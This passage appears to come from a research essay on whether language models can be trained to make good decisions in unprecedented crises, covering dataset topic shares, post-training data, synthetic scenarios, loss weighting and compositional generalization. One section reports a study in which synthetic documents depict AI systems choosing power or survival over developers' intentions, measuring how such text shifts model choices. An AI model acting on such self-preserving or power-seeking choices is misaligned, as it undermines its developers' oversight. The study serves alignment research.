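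Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic*, found 29 topics in conversations with language models, including fashion advice and cloud computing. One covered genetics, COVID-19 and biology, but none covered war or disaster. They name LMSYS-Chat-1M as their source, but they probably analyzed a different set from the same website, because their data include users' votes, which LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks, and responses from models released after its collection ended.

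The absence of a crisis cluster is weak evidence that nobody asked about crises. The 150 clusters average about 2,000 conversations each. If 1 percent of the 295,000 conversations were about crises, there would be about 3,000, but questions about sieges, epidemics and floods might be too different to form a cluster.

A finer classification does find them. Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025), in *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, used GPT-4o to sort 182,330 WildChat conversations into 455 subtopics. A conversation can belong to more than one subtopic. The table shows some of them.

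| Subtopic | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction and crossovers | 25,629 | 14.1% |
| Programming | 17,413 | 9.6% |
| Conflicts and wars | 1,088 | 0.60% |
| National security and crisis management | 543 | 0.30% |
| Infectious diseases and vaccines | 385 | 0.21% |
| Surgery and emergency care | 341 | 0.19% |

War, crisis management and infectious disease together account for about 1.1 percent of the conversations, although there were wars in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza during the period. Fan fiction accounts for more than twelve times as many. The share in which people asked what to do in a crisis is smaller than 1.1 percent, because "Conflicts and wars" is a subtopic of history and culture, and questions about vaccines are usually not about a current epidemic.

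The surgery and emergency care subtopic covers emergencies affecting one person. Learning to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is valuable, but it doesn't teach a model how to divide twelve ambulances among three flooded districts. Zhang, Kim and Deng also have a subtopic under personal advice for handling emergencies, threats or crises, but it has only about 30 conversations.

The counts are approximate because human annotators agreed only moderately on subtopics, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4o agreed with the humans about as well (0.61). Zhang and colleagues also kept only users with at least ten interactions, which may favor people who write long stories over people who ask one urgent question during a storm.

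### What an open developer trains on

Olmo 3 is one of the few recent projects to publish the contents of every stage of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues list the prompt sources for its reasoning models. Grouping the sources by category gives these percentages for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Category | Instruction tuning (2.27 million) | Preference training (200,000) | Reinforcement learning (about 105,000) |
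|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 42.2 | 20.3 | 28.8 |
| Coding | 29.5 | 11.7 | 22.0 |
| Chat and following instructions | 19.8 | 32.7 | 49.2 |
| Safety | 4.0 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Multilingual | 4.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Other and mixed | 0.2 | 27.3 | 0 |

The table has no category for emergencies, so any crisis content must be in the other categories, most likely the chat prompts. About 83,000 of the instruction-tuning prompts come from WildChat. If 1.1 percent of them concern war, crisis management or infectious disease, as in Zhang, Kim and Deng's sample, that is about 900 prompts, or 0.04 percent of all instruction-tuning prompts. The same calculation gives about 450 preference prompts, or 0.2 percent. These are rough minimums, since other sources may contain some crisis prompts and the developers removed some WildChat topics. But even if the true number were ten times higher, emergencies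 would make up only about 0.4 percent of instruction-tuning prompts.

The prompts in the safety category come from collections of harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's restrictions, and questions that a model should decline. They teach a model when to refuse, which is a different skill from helping an official who has a legitimate and urgent question in an emergency.

Other models have the same gaps because they reuse earlier data. Olmo 3 reuses prompts from Tulu 3, an earlier open post-training project, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's ordinary instruction and preference data unchanged. It adds examples of software tool use to the reasoning training data, but no examples of emergencies.

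### What reinforcement learning can reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. Ettinger and colleagues score mathematics answers with a program that compares them with a known solution, and code with a program that runs test cases. Another program checks whether an answer obeys constraints in the instructions. For chat, a second language model rates the answer between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer.

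Their training method then calculates how much better each attempt is than the average attempt at the same prompt:

A_i = r_i − mean(r),

where r_i is the score of attempt i. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts to advise the duty officer with the silent river gauge, and that only one suggests sending someone to look at the river. If that attempt scores 1 and the others 0, the mean is 0.125. Training then reinforces the successful attempt with a value of 0.875 and discourages each of the others with −0.125. If no attempt mentions the river, every score is 0, every A_i is 0, and the method discards the prompt because it has nothing to teach.

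Filters may remove prompts about unfamiliar emergencies even earlier. For one source of chat prompts, the developers had a small model write eight answers to each prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped with a reference answer. They discarded prompts with very high average overlap as too easy, and those with an average below 0.1 as too noisy or too difficult. A question about a new kind of emergency could easily fall below 0.1, since good advice can be worded in many ways and a small model might not give any good advice.

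Public descriptions of reinforcement-learning tasks in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern mathematics, code, search, office work and computer use. None seems to mention a simulator for disaster response, outbreak control or a failed supply chain. Researchers have built simulated epidemics and war games for language models, but mainly to test the models or study their behavior.

Commercial developers do not disclose how many of their instructions, preference judgments or reinforcement-learning tasks concern emergencies, who wrote them, or whether the people judging the answers had ever worked in an emergency. Some may already train on disaster exercises, but outsiders cannot tell from the published evidence.

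### Building a synthetic scenario

A developer could try to fill the gap by generating scenarios, starting with a taxonomy of the conditions that can vary. Ten hazards, five states of information (such as conflicting forecasts or a sensor that has stopped reporting), four levels of resources, four positions of authority and three time limits give 2,400 combinations. Forty scenarios for each would make 96,000, nearly as many prompts as Olmo 3 used in reinforcement learning. Generating the same number for each combination keeps common ones, such as a hurricane with plenty of warning, from making up most of the set.

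Next, a language model writes a scenario for each combination, stopping at the moment of decision. If the model chooses the ending first, it may plant clues to that ending, as historians do when they know how a war ended. It can instead start with the duty officer's logs, forecasts and messages, including some that are false or irrelevant, and add the outcome later or omit it.

Filtering removes scenarios that repeat one another or make no sense, such as an evacuation by a road that is already under water. For code, Ettinger and colleagues automated much of this work by having models write problems, solutions and tests, then keeping the examples whose solutions passed more than 80 percent of the tests. A program can check whether a boat could make four trips in an hour, but not whether a frightened resident would behave as the scenario describes. Emergency managers would have to check at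 least a sample of those reactions.

Scoring is the hardest step, since a scenario has no recorded outcome and a good decision can turn out badly. Experts could write a rubric for each scenario before they see any answers, with points for noticing that the gauge has failed, for starting to evacuate the nursing home early because that takes four hours, and for stating what new information would change the plan. Scoring only the final choice is riskier, because a model that guesses between "evacuate" and "wait" is right half the time. If it must also identify the least reliable of four reports and the slowest of five buildings to empty, guessing gets all three right only one time in 40.

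Finally, the developer mixes the scenarios with other data, which can weaken the model in other areas. When Ettinger and colleagues added synthetic reasoning examples to a late phase of pretraining, one coding score rose from 7.9 to 19.5 percent, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 55.2 to 53.7. The format of the added data also affects performance. In another test, they left in the markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the model then produced these markers in its own answers. Its score on school mathematics fell from 49 percent to 0.

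### Weighting rare examples

Suppose that emergencies make up 0.1 percent of what people ask an agent but 10 percent of its training examples. Training would then favor emergencies far more than use does. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each example by

w = p / q,

where p is the share of that kind of example in use and q is its share in training. The weight is 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 for an emergency and 0.999 / 0.9 = 1.11 for anything else. In a set of 1,000 examples, the 100 emergencies together count as 1, and the other 900 count as 999, which restores the original mix.

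Reweighting is more precise than training on the original mix because the model practices on 100 varied emergencies instead of one, so its training depends less on which emergency happened to be in the set. But the emergencies still contribute only 0.1 percent of the total, so a developer might decide not to reweight. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze theorem, an agent can still pursue the wrong goal after training if the situations that expose the error are rarer than the margin within which training stops. Weighting emergencies by 0.01 makes them rare again in this sense.

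Another reason to give emergencies more weight is that mistakes in them can do more harm. If a mistake in an emergency does h times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the weight should be hp / q. With h = 111, the weight for an emergency is 111 × 0.01 = 1.11, the same as for everything else. Leaving the examples unweighted therefore amounts to assuming that mistakes in emergencies are about 111 times as harmful. For an agent that helps run a hospital or a dam, that figure may be too low.

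The case for reweighting is strongest when the model must judge whether an emergency is happening. Suppose the word "evacuate" appears in 90 percent of emergency messages and 5 percent of ordinary ones, such as those about fire drills and novels. If 100 of 1,000 training messages are emergencies, the word appears in 90 of them and in 45 ordinary messages, so the model would learn that it signals an emergency two-thirds of the time. In actual use, where emergencies are much rarer, the figure is about 2 percent. An agent that kept the training figure would raise many false alarms, and people who have heard many false alarms are slower to leave in a real emergency. A developer could use weights when training the model to recognize emergencies and omit them when training it to act in one.

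### Synthetic documents about how AI systems behave

Some experiments have measured how synthetic text affects a model's choices. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model acts when told that it is an AI assistant. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on books, articles and interviews about AI safety. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers one action that serves the developers' intentions and one that serves the AI's own power or survival.

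Six other models wrote about 15 million documents for the 2,671 questions that came from articles. The documents include news stories, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and in each an AI faces a situation similar to the one in the question. In some the AI makes the safe choice and explains why, and in others it makes the harmful one. These models wrote no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks and tested whether the effect carried over to them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of mostly ordinary text, with synthetic text making up about 1 percent of the data for two of them. The table shows how often each model made the harmful choice.

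| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Safe examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding safe examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to questions that no document matched. Adding harmful examples had a smaller effect, which did not carry over. After identical instruction and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained with safe examples made the harmful choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points.

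These results make it plausible that a modest amount of synthetic text about crises could change how a model behaves in one. If adding good examples also works better than removing bad ones for disaster myths, developers could add accounts of crowds behaving sensibly without searching for every mention of a stampede. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives a reason why documents might work better than question-and-answer pairs. A model can quickly learn a context-specific pattern from such pairs, but it has to extract a more general idea from a document.

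But choosing between two answers is very different from making decisions in an emergency center. The models chose between actions already written out for them, and the safe choice was recognizable from its description. A duty officer seldom has options labeled that clearly. The textbook questions also concerned the same broad subject as the documents, AI safety, so the experiment shows transfer within a subject, but not whether documents about floods would help a model handle an explosion.

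Post-training may also undo part of the effect. In several settings, the model trained on the safe examples became slightly worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which were about AI systems seeking power or deceiving people, and the Olmo 3 safety data they used afterwards, which were mostly about users' harmful requests. A developer who added crisis documents to pretraining and then used post-training data with almost no emergencies would create a similar mismatch.

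### Practice at forecasting

Another proposal, from Lee and colleagues, is to train language models on real events by teaching them to forecast on a large scale. The questions would come from prediction markets, news articles, and public databases of figures such as economic growth. Forecasting resembles a duty officer's work because both require turning incomplete and conflicting reports into a probability. It also provides feedback from real outcomes, which synthetic scenarios lack.

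There is some evidence that models improve at forecasting. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the best language models had average Brier scores of about 0.12, close to the score of the public's median forecast (0.121) but worse than that of a group of expert forecasters (0.096). They also cite studies in which reinforcement learning improved forecasts. The models in the 2024 comparison are now old, so the gap between models and experts has probably changed.

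Rare events are much harder to learn this way. If an event has a true probability of 0.1 percent, a forecaster who always says 0.1 percent has an average Brier score of 0.000999, and one who always says zero scores 0.001. The difference is only one in a million, so training would barely distinguish a model that gives a dam failure its true probability from one that gives it zero. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes mistaken certainty far more severely. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the dam fails. But that penalty applies only if a failure appears in the training data, and 1,000 such questions would include about one.

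A model's disaster forecasts can be checked for consistency without waiting for a disaster. For example, the probability that a levee fails by midnight cannot be higher than the probability that it fails by the next morning, and the probabilities that it holds and that it fails must add up to 100 percent. Lee and colleagues describe a dataset that tests models on ten rules of this kind, and note that language models often break them. A developer could reward consistency on thousands of invented levees, although consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

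### What a generator cannot imagine

A generator's scenarios are limited by its own training text. If that text seldom shows what officials knew at the time, the generator has to make up those details, and it may draw on the panicking crowds and decisive leaders of films. A model trained on the result would learn the same mistakes again from 96,000 examples. The taxonomy doesn't prevent this, because it contains only the conditions that somebody thought to list. Generating more documents doesn't prevent it either, since the thousands that Tice and colleagues generated for each question describe variations on one situation.

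A physical simulator can supply part of a scenario, such as when floodwater reaches each street. The language model then has to write messages and reports that fit those times, but the simulator doesn't supply people's reactions. Li and colleagues simulated a graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents that moved and talked to one another in various emergencies. Language models produced the conversations, so that simulator has much the same limits in representing behavior as the model that generates the scenarios.

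The way they built it suggests that it would be better to involve people who do emergency work. The researchers spent about 16 months with a university emergency team, showing the team early versions and comparing results with real data. Even imperfect simulations led the team to explain roles, relationships and local conditions that no document had recorded. The team's decisions included how many volunteers to deploy, which exits to favor under different threats, where to put accessible seating and how to word announcements. Experts could write a few hundred seed scenarios around decisions like these, and a generator could vary the details.

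Experts overlook things too. For recurring events, this team usually started from the previous year's plan and made small improvements, which works well unless an emergency has no earlier plan to build on. Seeds from one American university would also contain little about a drought in Somalia. Gathering seeds from many countries, languages and kinds of organization would cost more but would probably add far more variety than generating another million documents.

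Records of real drills avoid some of these problems. The organizers decide beforehand which reports will be false and when the radio will fail, so there is a precise record of what each participant knew. The participants make their own choices, including strange ones that a generator would be unlikely to write. A developer could remove the organizers' plan, ask a model for its next decision at several points, and have the drill's evaluators score the answers. Drills also cover emergencies that are rare or have never happened, such as an attack on a power grid or an outbreak of an invented disease. However, participants know that no lives are at stake, so they may order an evacuation more readily than they would in a real emergency, when a recent false alarm might make them hesitate.

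## Combining familiar parts to handle an unprecedented crisis

Drills and generated scenarios would matter much less if a model could already handle an emergency unlike any in its training data. Defenders of abundant data argue that it can. Perhaps no city has faced a blackout, a false rumor, a fuel shortage and a dispute over who is in charge in the same week, but many cities have faced each of these, and the pretraining corpus describes them all. On this view, a model that understands each problem can work out what to do when they happen together. Researchers call this ability compositional generalization.

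### Counting the combinations

Suppose every emergency involves exactly four of 20 possible conditions. There are then 4,845 possible emergencies. A record of 100 past emergencies, even if no two were alike, would include about 2 percent of them.

The 20 conditions form only 190 pairs, however, and each emergency contains six, so the 100 emergencies have room for 600 pairs, more than three times the number needed. A well-chosen set of 35 emergencies would include every pair. Each condition has to appear with 19 others, three at a time, so it must occur in at least seven emergencies. Twenty conditions occurring seven times each, four to an emergency, make 35 emergencies.

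History doesn't choose emergencies this way. If the 100 were random, the chance that a particular group of m conditions appeared together at least once would be

1 − (1 − C(4, m) / C(20, m))¹⁰⁰,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The table gives the results.

| Conditions in the group | Possible groups | Groups in each emergency | Expected share in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
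| 1 | 20 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 190 | 6 | 96% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 4 | 30% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 1 | 2% |

If a record covered 100 emergencies, each combining four of 20 conditions chosen at random, about eight of the 190 possible pairs of conditions would be missing. Roughly one new emergency in five would contain at least one of those missing pairs. A real record is probably less even. Storms and blackouts often occur together, for example, and each repeat takes up space in the record without adding a new pair. If only five of the 100 emergencies involved unclear authority, they could pair it with at most 15 of the other 19 conditions.

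### When pairs are not enough

The value of an action a in an emergency can be written as a sum of effects,

V(a) = Σ u_i(a) + Σ u_ij(a) + Σ u_ijk(a) + …,

where the first sum covers the conditions present, the second covers pairs of them, the third covers groups of three, and so on. If the sums after the second are close to zero, a model that has learned how conditions interact in pairs can judge an action in any of the 4,845 emergencies. If they are large, it can be badly wrong.

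Officials might send out vans with loudspeakers to deny a false rumor. During a blackout the vans help, because people can't check the news. If the power is on but two offices dispute who is in charge, residents can compare the offices' statements with news broadcasts and hospital websites. But if the blackout, the rumor and the dispute occur together, each office may send vans with a different message, and residents can't check either one. The vans then do harm, which a model could not predict from cases that combine only two of these problems.

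A record can also include a pair without revealing its effect. Each emergency has one overall outcome but six pairs, so 100 outcomes can't determine 190 separate effects. A written account can reveal more than the outcome alone if it explains, for example, that the fuel ran short because the pumps had no electricity. This is another reason detailed accounts of decisions are more useful than casualty figures.

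### Early failures

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2018 that neural networks could fail at very simple combinations. Their networks learned to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, and learned "jump" by itself, but generally could not carry out "jump twice". *-CFQ* (2020) tested models on translating questions into database queries and found that new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, although more data kept helping.

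*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments from 2022 in which larger models did little or no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, when researchers retrained them for the task. Larger models did improve on smaller ones when both learned from examples in the prompt, but they still did worse than smaller retrained models. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that language models did well on short multiplications and logic puzzles but failed as the number of steps grew, apparently because they were matching pieces of solutions they had seen. All these models are now far behind the leading ones.

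### Writing with several skills at once

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a large language model could produce combinations absent from its training text. The test randomly draws k skills from a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and one topic from a list of 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing or dueling. The model must then write a short text on the topic that uses all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. Another model grades the text, giving one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. When the researchers took the test themselves with four skills, they needed more than seven minutes per question.

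The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts. The stricter version left out 17 common skills and gave no point for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

| Model and version | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not tested |
| GPT-4, original | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
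| GPT-4, stricter | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |

Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of the successful combinations could have been in the training text. If a skill appears in a share p_s of sentences, a topic in a share p_t, and the corpus has L sentences, the share of combinations that it contains is at most

p_s^k × p_t × L.

Estimates from the RedPajama corpus put this at 7 percent for five skills and 0.1 percent for six. In the stricter version, GPT-4 succeeded 12 percent of the time with five skills and 8 percent with six, so at least two-fifths of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, must have been new combinations. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. It also uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's undisclosed training data.

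Arora and Goyal had offered an explanation for such results in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). Their theory assumes that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and it defines a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on the pieces that require it. According to published measurements of how training scales, making a model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves its avoidable errors. The theory then implies that the larger model is at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four.

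On that reasoning, a model about 100 times larger than one that can handle single conditions should be able to handle four together. But the guarantee covers only most combinations, and the rare ones could be among the exceptions. It also assumes random mixing, whereas blackouts accompany storms far more often than they accompany disputes over authority. Arora and Goyal state that their measure of competence doesn't cover cases where the mixture of text changes.

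The task in *Skill-Mix* is also easier than a crisis because a writer can deal with the skills almost one at a time. Adding a metaphor to a paragraph about sewing, for example, hardly changes what counts as a red herring. In a crisis, each condition can change the right response to the others.

### Variety of combinations and volume of data

More recent experiments, mostly in small artificial worlds, suggest that the variety of combinations in training matters more than the number of examples. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on pictures that combined two features, such as color and shape, and tested them on pairings left out of training. When each feature had three values and training included two of the three pairings for each value, accuracy was 27 to 95 percent lower on the missing pairings, depending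 on the dataset. In a test with fewer pairings, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 percent with four times as many pictures of the same pairings.

Adding pairings worked much better. Once training included more than three-quarters of all pairings, accuracy on the rest passed 90 percent on most datasets. The classifiers needed this much variety even though they only had to name the two features, which do not interact.

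A model needs far fewer examples when its representations of the parts add up to its representation of the whole. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a model represents a red square as the vector for red plus the vector for square, seeing two pairings for each color and each shape can be enough for it to recognize all the others. With 20 colors and 20 shapes, that is 40 of 400 pairings. Large pretrained image models partly represented images this way, and they generalized better than a network trained from scratch, though not perfectly.

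A bigger dataset does not necessarily contain the needed variety of combinations. In LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images, most of the adjective-noun combinations researchers examined never occurred. Their examples of rare or missing combinations include "melted apple".

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built large families of artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a fixed set, much as each emergency here combines four of 20 conditions. They trained ordinary neural networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest, in some experiments withholding as many as 99.9 percent. Larger networks and more training tasks led to success on the withheld tasks, and the number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the family. This doesn't contradict the image experiments,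 because Redhardt and colleagues increased the number of different tasks, not the number of examples of the same ones. In a family of a million tasks, the remaining 0.1 percent is 1,000 tasks, ten times the 100 emergencies.

The choice of training tasks made a large difference. If a module never appeared in training, the networks could not learn it. They also failed when the modules formed separate groups that never appeared together, because several rules then fitted the training data equally well. Text about crises could have this gap if accounts of epidemics never involved a dispute over who was in charge and accounts of coups never mentioned disease. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but performance dropped noticeably on tasks that involved rarely trained modules. By that standard, a model could cope with a surplus of text about COVID-19 but would do worse on crises involving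 drought if it had seen little text about droughts.

These experiments also weaken the claim that composition works only when effects are pairwise. In the artificial tasks, all the chosen modules interacted at once, but always by the same fairly simple rule. A network that learned the rule could apply it to modules that had never appeared together. Some effects in a crisis may work like this. The rival vans are a problem because an announcement helps only if people know whom to believe, a general principle that a model could have learned from disputed elections or product recalls. A model can't do this where no such principle exists or where nobody has written it down.

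The networks also received an unambiguous description of every task, whereas in a real emergency a duty officer may not know for hours whether a report is true or only a rumor. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that practical instructions can be ambiguous or incomplete, and that nobody yet knows which mixtures of real-world data would support composition.

### Learning procedures from documents

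If general principles and procedures are what transfer, it matters whether language models learn them from text or mainly store answers. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each document in a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, to factual questions and three kinds of simple mathematical problem.

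The documents that influenced the models' answers to factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. For mathematical problems, the same document often had a similar influence on many questions of one kind. The most influential documents for these problems tended to demonstrate a method with a formula or code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a strategy they had put together from documents with similar reasoning, rather than retrieving answers.

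Emergency text also contains many procedures, including triage rules, evacuation checklists and manuals on dividing command among agencies. If these work as the mathematical documents did, a hundred pages that explain how to ration fuel could be more useful in a new shortage than a million articles about an old one. But a formula gives the right answer whenever someone applies it correctly, while an evacuation checklist leaves judgments to the reader, such as whether the forecast is good enough to act on. The mathematical result also doesn't show that models apply methods equally well to unusual cases. An older and smaller model multiplied common numbers much more accurately than rare ones, although the method is the same for both.

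A model can also learn procedures from material with no particular subject. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained language models first on abstract, structured data, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training improved later learning in several domains, and what it taught the models complemented the ordinary data. A developer might try the same with abstract allocation problems, such as dividing a few vehicles among many calls that arrive at random, though there seems to be no published attempt to do this for emergencies.

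### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well AI systems handle environments they have never encountered. Its small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to work out by experimenting what the moves do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The best score for an AI model around the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50 percent. In September, the Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had scored 62.7 percent.

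That figure comes from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The standard figure is the fair one for comparing models, but the gap suggests that performance in a long, unfamiliar situation depends heavily on how well the surrounding software tracks what has already happened. An agent in an emergency center would presumably benefit from a good log for the same reason.

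The rise within six months makes it hard to argue that AI models cannot deal with situations absent from their training data. Like a crisis, the games require a player to act before understanding the situation, choose actions partly for the information they provide, and give up an explanation when the evidence contradicts it. A duty officer who sends someone to check a river gauge that has stopped reporting is also acting to get information.

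The games leave out most of the other difficulties. They avoid language and outside knowledge, so there are no false reports to weigh and no other people whose fear, pride or memory of last year's false alarm affects the outcome. The rules don't change while the player learns them, and losing hurts nobody, whereas delaying a flood warning to see what happens could kill people. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can explore, but weak evidence that it can decide well when exploring is too slow or too dangerous. The score also doesn't show how much a developer has trained the model on similar games.

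### Models that have not read about the world wars

Another way to test composition is to train a model only on old text. Writers before 1913 described alliances, railway timetables, mass conscription and heavy artillery, but no one had seen them combine as they did in 1914. A model trained on that text would have learned about each of these but, unlike current models, not about the war that followed.

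Such models now exist. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.24 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English text published from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. To test its knowledge, they measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 historical events were to the model, using a metric closely related to perplexity. Surprise was higher for events after the cutoff, while for a modern model it stayed roughly flat across the centuries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, found a similar rise in a 13-billion-weight model trained on text published before 1931.

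These results confirm that the models did not expect later events, but don't show whether they would make sensible decisions during those events. Nobody appears to have tested how one makes decisions in an unfamiliar crisis. The closest experiment tested computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave talkie several example programs in Python and 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved only very simple problems, by writing one-line programs or making small changes to an example. In its best-known success, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger versions have improved slowly.

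Two weaknesses would complicate a test on 1914. The first is limited general ability. In Luo and colleagues' test, the 1913 model gave a correct account, including the year, of only 6 percent of the events before its cutoff, and talkie managed about 35 percent of those before its own. If either gave the cabinets of July 1914 bad advice, it might be because the model was weak. The second is leakage, in which modern text enters the data through wrongly dated documents or later editors' notes. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the later division of Germany.

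The historical models also differ in which events their training data leave out. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models on text from 1800 through 1918, so their data include almost all of the First World War. These models have at most 349 million weights and can only continue a text, not answer questions. Other researchers have trained small models on newspapers, with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. Some of these cutoffs fall before the Cuban missile crisis, but the models only fill in missing words, so they could not realistically advise a president.

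A better experiment would use an invented crisis, which no model could remember, and models that differ only in their training cutoff. The Ranke-4B project, described by Luo and colleagues, has trained 4-billion-weight models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Researchers could give each model the same fictional dispute between great powers and ask historians to judge the advice without knowing which model wrote it. If the 1946 model gave clearly better advice, it would probably have learned something from reading about two world wars that it did not learn from the parts alone. The researchers would have to train the models on equal amounts of text. Otherwise the later one might do better only because it had read more.
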